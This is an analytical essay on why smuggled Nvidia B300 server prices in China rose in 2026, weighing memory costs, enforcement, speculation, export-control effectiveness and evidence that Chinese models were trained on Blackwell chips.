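TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory accounts for 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026. Its share of the price of a B300 server is smaller because the GPUs are so expensive. A server with 3 terabytes of ordinary memory contains the equivalent of 1,536 DDR5 chips of 16 gigabits each. The contract price of one such chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar:

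- October 2025: 1,536 × $8.70 = about $13,000
- September 2026: 1,536 × $48 = about $74,000

The increase of about $60,000 equals 0.4 million yuan. Over roughly the same period, the price of an in-stock B300 server in Shenzhen rose by 11 million yuan.

The high-bandwidth memory next to the GPUs adds another 18,432 gigabits. TechRadar reports that HBM4, a newer type than the B300 uses, was heading towards $4 per gigabit. Even at that price, the server's high-bandwidth memory would cost about $74,000. Even if it had been free in 2025, the two kinds of memory together would explain only $134,000, or about 8% of the increase in Shenzhen.

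Memory accounted for more of the increase in April, when the Chinese price had risen less. If the price of DRAM had tripled by then, that would have added about $27,000 to the cost of a server with 3 terabytes of memory, about half of the $50,000 increase in the US price that Reuters reported.

The effect of that $50,000 rise on the Chinese price depends on how middlemen set their margins. Caulkins and Reuter describe two possibilities for drugs. In the additive model, each middleman passes on only the extra dollars, so the Chinese price also rises by $50,000, or 0.35 million yuan. In the multiplicative model, margins are a percentage of the price, so a 10% rise in the United States becomes a 10% rise in China, or 0.4 million yuan. The models give very different answers for cocaine but similar ones for B300 servers, because the US and Chinese server prices were fairly close in late 2025.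 In both models, the US price rise accounts for 12% to 13% of the 3 million yuan increase in China.

The US price may understate the worldwide shortage, though. DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026), a machine-written brief about Nvidia's November earnings call, reports that rents for the B300 had risen by more than 60% since its launch. Nvidia sells to its big customers at negotiated prices and makes them wait when chips are short, so a shortage can raise rents and lengthen delivery times before it raises server prices. Black-market prices can rise immediately. Part of the 2.6 million yuan that looks specific to China may therefore reflect a worldwide shortage that led American buyers to wait longer instead of paying more.

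By late November, a worldwide shortage could explain only a small part of the gap. If US server prices had risen by 60%, a $500,000 server would have cost $800,000, while Shenzhen sellers were asking more than $3 million. Stan reported that sellers outside China were offering thousands of B300 GPUs at the time. If a shortage had been the main reason for the Shenzhen price, those chips should have been almost as expensive as the ones in Shenzhen.

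### Did the missing H200s push the price up?

Chinese companies could not buy the H200 legally in late 2025 either, so its absence alone can't explain why the B300 became more expensive afterwards. But buyers' expectations changed. When President Trump announced in December that he would allow the sales, companies that needed chips had a reason to wait instead of paying smugglers. As the months passed and Chinese customs kept the H200 out, some of them probably returned to the black market. This fits what the Reuters sources said, that uncertainty over the H200 had fuelled the recent rise.

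The customs block may have hindered smuggling too. An officer with orders to look for H200s might also stop a B300 server, even if the tax on it had been paid. In that case, Beijing and Washington were both reducing the black-market supply at the same time, and no one can tell from the price alone which government had more effect.

Switching to Chinese chips was not easy. Tom's Hardware reported in June that big Chinese data centres were still testing Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which had launched in March. One trader said rising component costs had made it harder to move away from Nvidia. A company that switches usually has to buy complete new servers, including memory at 2026 prices, even though it already owns the memory in its old Nvidia machines.

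The price of a B300 server in stock kept rising when the first substantial H200 deliveries arrived in August, from over 12 million yuan early that month to over 15 million in September. This is only weak evidence about the crackdown's effect on prices, because the deliveries were small compared with the smuggling of 2025 and buyers may have expected few more.

### Was it speculation?

Speculators can push up the price by buying servers and keeping them out of use until they can sell for more. Servers suit this because they last for years, though they lose value when Nvidia releases something better. An expected price rise also gives owners a reason to delay selling and companies a reason to buy early.

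Most of the people Caijing met in Shenzhen were middlemen who never owned a server, so they were not speculators in this sense. Their work could involve two months of phone calls, but it didn't reduce the number of machines in China.

Some of the actual buyers clearly wanted to use the machines. Lin Qian, a former partner at a foreign investment bank, told Caijing that she and her friends had built a data centre in Guizhou province when servers were still fairly cheap. It has about 512 H200s, 64 B300s and 128 H100s, and a big internet company has rented all of them. Her greatest regret was not buying more. Her profits also encourage others to buy servers as an investment, but investors who rent them out add to the computing power available in China.

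Rents help to tell the two motives apart, because nobody rents a server to resell it. In April, rent would have covered the price of a server in about three years, so a buyer didn't need to expect further price rises. At the November price and the same rent, it would have taken nearly ten years. Speculation is therefore more likely to have caused the later increases than the one Reuters reported, unless rents in China also rose several times over.

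### What do the timing and the A100 show?

Reuters's sources said prices were already rising before the Supermicro arrests on 19 March and rose faster afterwards. If the traders who spoke to Leiphone remembered correctly, most of the increase came between mid-February and the end of April. Memory prices had been rising since before the new year, so they can hardly explain such a sudden jump.

Demand is harder to rule out, because the surge in the use of Chinese models that Morgan Stanley described also happened in February and March. A company that ran short of computing power then would have started looking for servers just as smugglers were becoming nervous. Enforcement could also explain the slower rise before the arrests, because American prosecutors had already announced smuggling cases in November and December, and some traders may have become more careful then.

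There was no single turning point after April. The Taiwanese charges in August and Nvidia's limits on renting abroad in November may each have added to the price. Downing wrote in early November that Chinese companies were running short of both rented chips and the weaker Nvidia cards they could still buy, but sellers had been raising their prices for months by then. The American rule on renting came later, when a B300 server already cost about $2.8 million.

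Many A100 servers had reached China before the crackdown, some of them legally, so their owners faced no new smuggling costs. Yet by June the price of an A100 server had tripled, while the price of a DGX B300 had doubled. Higher costs for smugglers can't directly explain the A100's rise, so companies must have wanted the old machines more than before.

However, buyers may have wanted A100 servers because of the crackdown. A company that can't find a B300 server at an acceptable price may buy several A100 servers instead. The comparison separates smugglers' costs from buyers' demand, but it can't separate new demand from demand that the crackdown diverted to older machines. It would help to know whether A100 prices also tripled outside China, because that would mean the cause was worldwide.

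Memory prices may also have pushed up the price of A100 servers. These servers use DDR4, an older type of memory, and one with a terabyte contains the equivalent of 1,024 chips of 8 gigabits each. At the October price of $27.50 a chip, that much memory would cost about $28,000 (190,000 yuan) new, almost as much as the whole server had cost in late 2025. Memory was cheaper in June, and used memory sells for less than new, but memory could still explain a noticeable part of the increase.

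### Can the increase be divided between the causes?

Even with perfect data, the answer would depend on what smugglers would have done without the crackdown. Suppose Chinese companies bought 100 smuggled servers in late 2025 at 4 million yuan each, and demand then grew by 40%. The table again calculates the number of servers as buyers' total spending divided by the price. It leaves out the rise in world prices.

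| Situation | Servers sold | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 100 | 4 million yuan |
| More demand, and smugglers bring in as many servers as buyers want | 140 | 4 million yuan |
| More demand, but smugglers can't get more than 100 servers | 100 | 5.6 million yuan |
| Crackdown, with no growth in demand | 80 | 5 million yuan |
| Crackdown and more demand | 80 | 7 million yuan |

If smugglers could have met the extra demand at the old price, the price would have stayed at 4 million yuan without the crackdown, so the crackdown caused the whole increase. But most of the increase also depended on growing demand, since the crackdown alone would have raised the price only to 5 million. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so it would be misleading to attribute, say, 60% of the increase to the crackdown and 40% to demand.

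If smugglers could not have obtained more than 100 servers even without the crackdown, the price would still have reached 5.6 million yuan. In that case, the crackdown added 1.4 million yuan, a little under half of the increase.

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled computing power tripled in 2025, which suggests that smugglers could expand quickly. But Nvidia's chips were in shorter supply worldwide in 2026, so smugglers might have had trouble finding enough servers even without the crackdown. The answer for this example probably lies between the two cases, closer to the one in which the crackdown caused the whole increase.

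If demand grew more, the crackdown could have mattered less. If demand had doubled, a price of 7 million yuan would mean that 114 servers reached Chinese buyers, more than before the arrests. In that case, the crackdown raised the price only if smugglers would otherwise have brought in even more.

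## Does the high price show that the export controls work?

That depends on what one expects the controls to do. They could make computing power more expensive in China, reduce how much of it China has, or slow the progress of Chinese AI. The price of a B300 server is direct evidence only of how expensive computing power is. Judging whether China has less of it requires a count of China's chips and an estimate of how many it would have had without the controls. Judging the effect on Chinese AI also requires comparing Chinese models with American ones and determining whether a lack of chips explains the difference.

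### How much more does computing power cost in China?

An eight-GPU server that runs constantly for four years provides 280,320 GPU-hours (8 × 24 × 365 × 4). Dividing the server's price by that number gives the hardware cost of using one GPU for an hour.

| Price of a B300 server | Place and date | Hardware cost per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| $550,000 | United States, April 2026 | $1.96 |
| $1 million | China, April 2026 | $3.57 |
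| $3 million | China, late November 2026 | $10.70 |

Electricity adds about 17 cents an hour at 0.7 yuan per kilowatt-hour. The owner also pays for the building, staff, repairs and interest.

The highest rent that Reuters reported in April was about $4.65 per GPU-hour. At that rent, a server in constant use would bring in about $1.3 million over four years. An owner who had paid $1 million would recover the hardware cost in that period if customers used the server at least 77% of the time. An owner who had paid $3 million would recover less than half of it, even with constant use.

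A buyer who pays $3 million must therefore expect a better return than the April rent would provide. One who plans to rent the server out needs an average of $10.70 an hour for four years, or $13.38 if the server is idle a fifth of the time. One who expects to resell it for $2.5 million after a year needs only $7.13, but could lose a lot of money if Washington or Beijing relaxes its rules before then. A company that needs the server for its own AI model may buy regardless of rents if waiting for a cheaper one would delay the model by several months.

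The disadvantage looks smaller against American rents. A B300 GPU rented for $7.19 an hour in the United States in late November, so $10.70 is about 1.5 times what an American customer paid, even though the server cost more than five times as much. American rents include electricity and the owner's profit, and they are high partly because chips are scarce in the United States too.

Chinese companies also paid much less than the November price for most of the computing power they use. If a company bought 100 servers at $570,000 in late 2025 and ten more at $3 million a year later, it paid an average of about $790,000. That average is only 39% higher than the 2025 price, even though the price itself rose more than fivefold. High prices therefore hurt a company that is expanding quickly much more than one that already has most of the chips it needs.

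### How much computing power does China have?

China has about 10% of the AI computing power that the world has acquired since 2022, and the United States has 72%, according to Epoch AI's October estimates, which the Taiwanese site Yam News summarised. The American share of new computing power in the first half of 2026 was 78%. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, so the average AI chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

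Other recent estimates of the American lead are similar. Dan Wang puts it at roughly seven to one in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* (2026). *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), a paper for the research organisation Forethought, uses nine to one.

A Chinese estimate gives a much smaller gap. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering said in September that China had 21% of "global computing capacity" and the United States 46%, according to *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. His figures probably include ordinary computing as well as AI chips, which would make them a poor measure of the controls' effect.

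These shares give a rough number of chips. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports Epoch AI data on more than 60 of the world's largest AI data centres, three of them in China. Together, the 60-plus data centres have the capacity of about 12 million H100s, or 27% of the world's AI computing power. That implies a world total of about 44 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, of which China's 10% would be 4.4 million. This is well above ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million, probably in part because China has added chips since that estimate.

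ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reported in October that renting chips abroad gave Chinese companies the equivalent of about 1 million more H100s in 2026 and would give them 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Rented chips would then make up almost a fifth of the computing power available to Chinese companies. If the November rule ends most of these rentals, Chinese companies will lose more computing power than the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong could add.

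On these figures, China has far less computing power than the United States, but the controls are only one possible reason, since American companies also have more money to spend on data centres. A better test is to compare China with what it would have had without the controls, which we can estimate crudely from the two Epoch AI shares. If Chinese companies had acquired the same number of chips, but as powerful on average as everyone else's, China's share would have been 18% instead of 10%.

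The true effect could be larger, because Chinese companies might also have bought more chips without the controls. It could be smaller if some of them would have chosen cheap, weak chips anyway. Part of the difference comes from US controls on chipmaking machines rather than on the chips themselves.

Chips that the controls keep out of China probably go to someone else. CNAS (2026) argues that chip production now limits how fast the world can build AI data centres, since new factories take years to complete. If, without the controls, 8 percentage points of the world's computing power had gone to China instead of the United States, the American lead would be 64% to 18%, or about 3.6 to one, half the current ratio.

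### Are Chinese developers short of chips?

Chinese executives have complained mostly about the November rule on renting. Martin Lau of Tencent, for example, said it set everyone back. Parekh cites a November report in The Information that Chinese AI companies face a "dire future" as the United States limits their access to chips and to the outputs of American models. Such statements are hard to check, and a company may exaggerate a shortage to win import permission from Beijing or play it down to reassure investors.

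Job advertisements are less direct evidence, but companies may be more honest in them. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) found that ByteDance was looking into alternatives to Nvidia chips. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, boasted to applicants that it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Chinese chips. Epoch AI's best guess is that Chinese developers often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for pre-training large models, the first and usually the longest stage of training.

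Poe Zhao, founder of the publication Hello China Tech, said that training on Chinese chips "usually takes more time and more engineering", according to China Money Network. But some companies would train on Chinese chips even if they had plenty of Nvidia chips, because Beijing wants them to.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Wang estimates that the leading American developers are six to nine months ahead of their Chinese competitors. Parekh thinks the lead is now nine months, up from three to six.

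User ratings suggest that the models are closer. In March 2026 the best American model was 2.7 percentage points ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. In early 2023 the gap was between 17.5 and 31.6 points. An unsigned website, *US vs China*, quotes these figures from Stanford's AI Index. Most people can't tell apart two good answers to an everyday question, so Arena ratings may not reflect differences that matter in harder work such as programming or research.

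China is further behind in computing power than in models. According to Epoch AI's figures, the world's total computing power doubled in about seven months, from about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to 44 million in July. If American computing power grows at that rate, a country with a seventh as much is about 20 months behind, because a sevenfold increase takes almost three doublings.

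Part of the explanation is that no developer can use all of its country's chips. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives older figures in which Google had about 15% of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI had 5–10% and DeepSeek had barely 1%. The computing power that matters for a model is the amount one project can bring together, so China could narrow the gap by concentrating its chips in fewer companies. Chinese developers can also learn from published American research, and the US government accuses them of training their models to imitate American ones.

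It is too early to see much effect from the 2026 crackdown. A developer has to install new servers, run experiments on them and then train a model for months before releasing it. A server that failed to arrive in April would mostly have contributed to models released in late 2026 or 2027. Even if the American lead grew in November, high server prices may not be the cause, because at the time American AI companies were also making their models harder to copy.

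The same lead in computing power may matter more in future. Parrack argues that as AI systems do more of the AI research, a country with more chips can run more of these systems and more experiments at once. If so, the controls could slow Chinese AI substantially in a few years, even if they have done little so far.

### Traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models

In November 2026, researchers found evidence that several of China's best AI developers had used Blackwell chips such as the B300. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, examined models that anyone can download. Developers often keep their hardware secret, and Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no public sign of the training chips for more than 40% of models.

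DePue's method relies on a model's numbers before training starts. A program fills the model with values that look random but are fully determined by one starting number, called the seed. The GPU divides this job among many parallel workers, called threads, and the number of threads determines where each value goes. With four threads, the first one fills positions 1, 5 and 9, while with five it fills 1, 6 and 11.

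Different chips use different numbers of threads. A GPU contains many small processors, called streaming multiprocessors, and in a large enough model each runs 2,048 threads for this job:

- H100, H200 and H800: 132 × 2,048 = 270,336 threads
- B200 and B300: 148 × 2,048 = 303,104 threads
- GB200 and GB300: 152 × 2,048 = 311,296 threads

The GB200 and GB300 are Blackwell chips too, but Nvidia combines them with its own central processors.

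Training then changes most of the values. Some hardly move, such as those for words that never appeared in the training text, and others stay faintly related to their starting values. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and thread layouts for the one that best matched these traces. He then tested that combination on parts of the model he had left out of the search, according to *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026).

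With so many combinations, some will match well by luck. DePue calculated that the best lucky match would be about 8 standard deviations above the average, while the strongest evidence for each Chinese model was between 49 and 1,385 above it. The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. For two of the Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, the researchers reproduced the match on real Blackwell chips.

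The table shows when each developer's models changed, and how many Blackwell GPUs Unemployment Labs estimates the developer needed for the final training run. The estimates are rough, and the one for Kimi K3 ranges from 1,000 to 8,000 GPUs.

| Developer | Last main model matching the older Hopper chips | First models matching Blackwell | Estimated GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | V4-Flash, April 2026 | 1,000–1,500 |
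| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | V4-Pro, April 2026 | 2,000–2,500 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 2,000–3,000 |
| MiniMax | M2.7, April 2026 | M3, June 2026 | 500–600 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash, August 2026 | Ling-3.1-flash, October 2026 | 1,100–1,650 |

A sixth model, Kimi K3.1-Pro, also matched Blackwell, but it has the same seed as K3 and may be a later version of it. The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu and Tencent still matched Hopper.

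AMD's MI300X can produce the same patterns if an engineer switches off some of its processors. But Nvidia and AMD chips round a few numbers differently, and this rules out AMD for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Of 377 values where the chips disagree, 363 in the published model matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. AMD could not be ruled out this way for the other models, but a developer using the MI300X would have had to set up a whole cluster in this unusual way. The MI300X also needs a US licence for export to China.

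The patterns come from the chip that created the model's starting values, and a developer could in theory have trained the model on a different one. They also don't show where the chips were. White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in the summer that Moonshot had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek had used thousands of chips dismantled abroad and brought into China. Nvidia called the claim "far-fetched". China Money Network relayed both accounts.

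DeepSeek released its V4 models in April, so it almost certainly had its Blackwell chips before the March arrests. Ant Group's October model is more relevant, because Ant probably trained it in the summer. But Ant could have used chips it had bought earlier or rented abroad, since renting abroad was still legal.

The five training runs would have needed between 6,600 and 9,250 GPUs if they had all happened at once. That is about 3% of the chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China in 2025. So the controls could keep out most of the chips that Chinese companies want and still leave enough for the best developers to train their models. But this count covers only final training runs, and developers also use chips for experiments, failed runs and serving customers.

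The November price would make it much harder for a developer with no servers to start. Suppose it needed 2,500 GPUs for 75 days, roughly what Unemployment Labs estimates for Kimi K3. The hardware cost of those 4.5 million GPU-hours would be about $9 million at the US server price and $48 million at $3 million a server. Many AI companies could afford either. But the developer would first have to find 313 servers for sale and buy them for about $940 million, instead of $172 million at the US price.

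### Is the premium proof of scarcity?

Semafor read the April price as a sign that US restrictions had hurt China's technology industry. Supporters of the controls want them to have this effect. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* urges democratic countries not to make it easier for China's Communist Party to catch up, and warns of an authoritarian victory "on the back of American compute". Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, also has a commercial interest in the controls because it competes with Chinese developers.

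The premium is good evidence of scarcity in the sense that a company would not pay $3 million for a server if it could get enough of them at $550,000. But a boom in Chinese AI, which supporters of the controls do not want, would also raise the price.

In late 2025, more than three years after the controls began, the premium was somewhere between 14% and 43%. If a high premium proves that the controls work, as supporters argue, that low one suggests that they had barely worked until then. Supporters could reply that the rules were sound and Washington had only failed to enforce them. In that case, the 2026 price would be a reason to hire more inspectors and prosecutors.

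### Do the controls build up Chinese rivals?

Jensen Huang has warned that the controls encourage rival Chinese chips. His warning is reasonable, even though it suits Nvidia, which would earn billions from selling to China. When a B300 server costs $3 million, a Chinese company will pay more for a Huawei server and put more effort into making it work.

How much Huawei can benefit from the extra demand depends on how much it can produce. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. They expect Huawei's products to improve substantially by 2030 but think the company is unlikely to catch up, because the controls restrict what it needs most to expand production. For now, strong demand at home also keeps Huawei out of Nvidia's other markets. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei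 shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported in September that the company had put its plans to sell AI chips abroad on hold.

Huang could still be right in the long run. If China learns to make good chips in large numbers, the controls will have shut Nvidia out of a huge market and given the United States only some extra time. Supporters might still consider that worthwhile if the lead in AI is settled during that time.

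### Can China use more, weaker chips?

Huang also argues that China has so much green energy that its AI companies could use more low-efficiency chips. Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, told the news agency AFP that Chinese companies can afford the extra power and cost because electricity is cheap and the state subsidises Chinese chips. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how China's rapid construction of power plants could help it narrow the gap, while American data centres struggle to get enough electricity.

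Huang and Wu are right that the electricity bill is bearable. If weaker chips used five times as much electricity as a B300 for the same work, the electricity for each B300-hour of work would cost about 87 cents instead of 17 cents. The extra 70 cents is less than half of what the April premium added to the hourly hardware cost of a smuggled B300.

But China also has to make or import the chips. Huawei's data centre in Horinger has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI computing, yet Cottier and Bye expect it to remain far behind America's Colossus 2 until at least 2028 (*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, 2026).

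A larger number of weaker chips may be enough for inference. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), another Global Times article, describes a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made AI cards in Zhengzhou that could handle 5–10% of the country's token demand if it did nothing else, so ten to twenty such clusters could have handled all of it. The newspaper promotes Chinese technology, and demand is growing so fast that more clusters would soon be needed, but China could plausibly build several.

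Chinese models can also spread without any chips in China. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the American lead in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese developers, because foreign data centres run Chinese models on American hardware. A Brazilian company can download Qwen and run it on Nvidia GPUs without giving any Chinese company access to them. The controls were not designed to prevent this, so Chinese AI could gain users around the world even while Chinese developers struggle to find chips.

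### Do open sales in Shenzhen mean that the controls have failed?

Traders in Shenzhen offer B300 servers to strangers, including a reporter from The Washington Post. These open sales show that Chinese police tolerate the trade, but they don't prove that the controls have failed, because a product can be sold openly and still be scarce.

A 445% tax on B300 servers would have a similar effect. It would raise the price of a $550,000 machine to $3 million, and most customers would buy fewer of them or none. In Shenzhen, though, the extra money goes to smugglers and middlemen instead of a government.

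How many fewer servers Chinese companies buy depends on the unknown elasticity of demand. At $3 million instead of $550,000, constant elasticities give these results:

- Elasticity of −0.5: 57% fewer servers
- Elasticity of −1: 82% fewer servers
- Elasticity of −2: 97% fewer servers

This calculation compares two prices on the same day, so it avoids the problem that growing demand can hide a change in supply. But it assumes buyers respond to a fivefold price rise the same way as to a small one. It also covers only B300 servers. A company that gives up on the B300 may use H200s or Huawei chips instead, and so lose less computing power than the percentages suggest.

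Open sales are a more serious problem for the controls' military purpose. A high price deters buyers who can't or won't pay it, such as universities and small start-ups. An army laboratory that needs eight GPUs to analyse satellite images can probably find $3 million, so China's armed forces may be among the last to stop buying.
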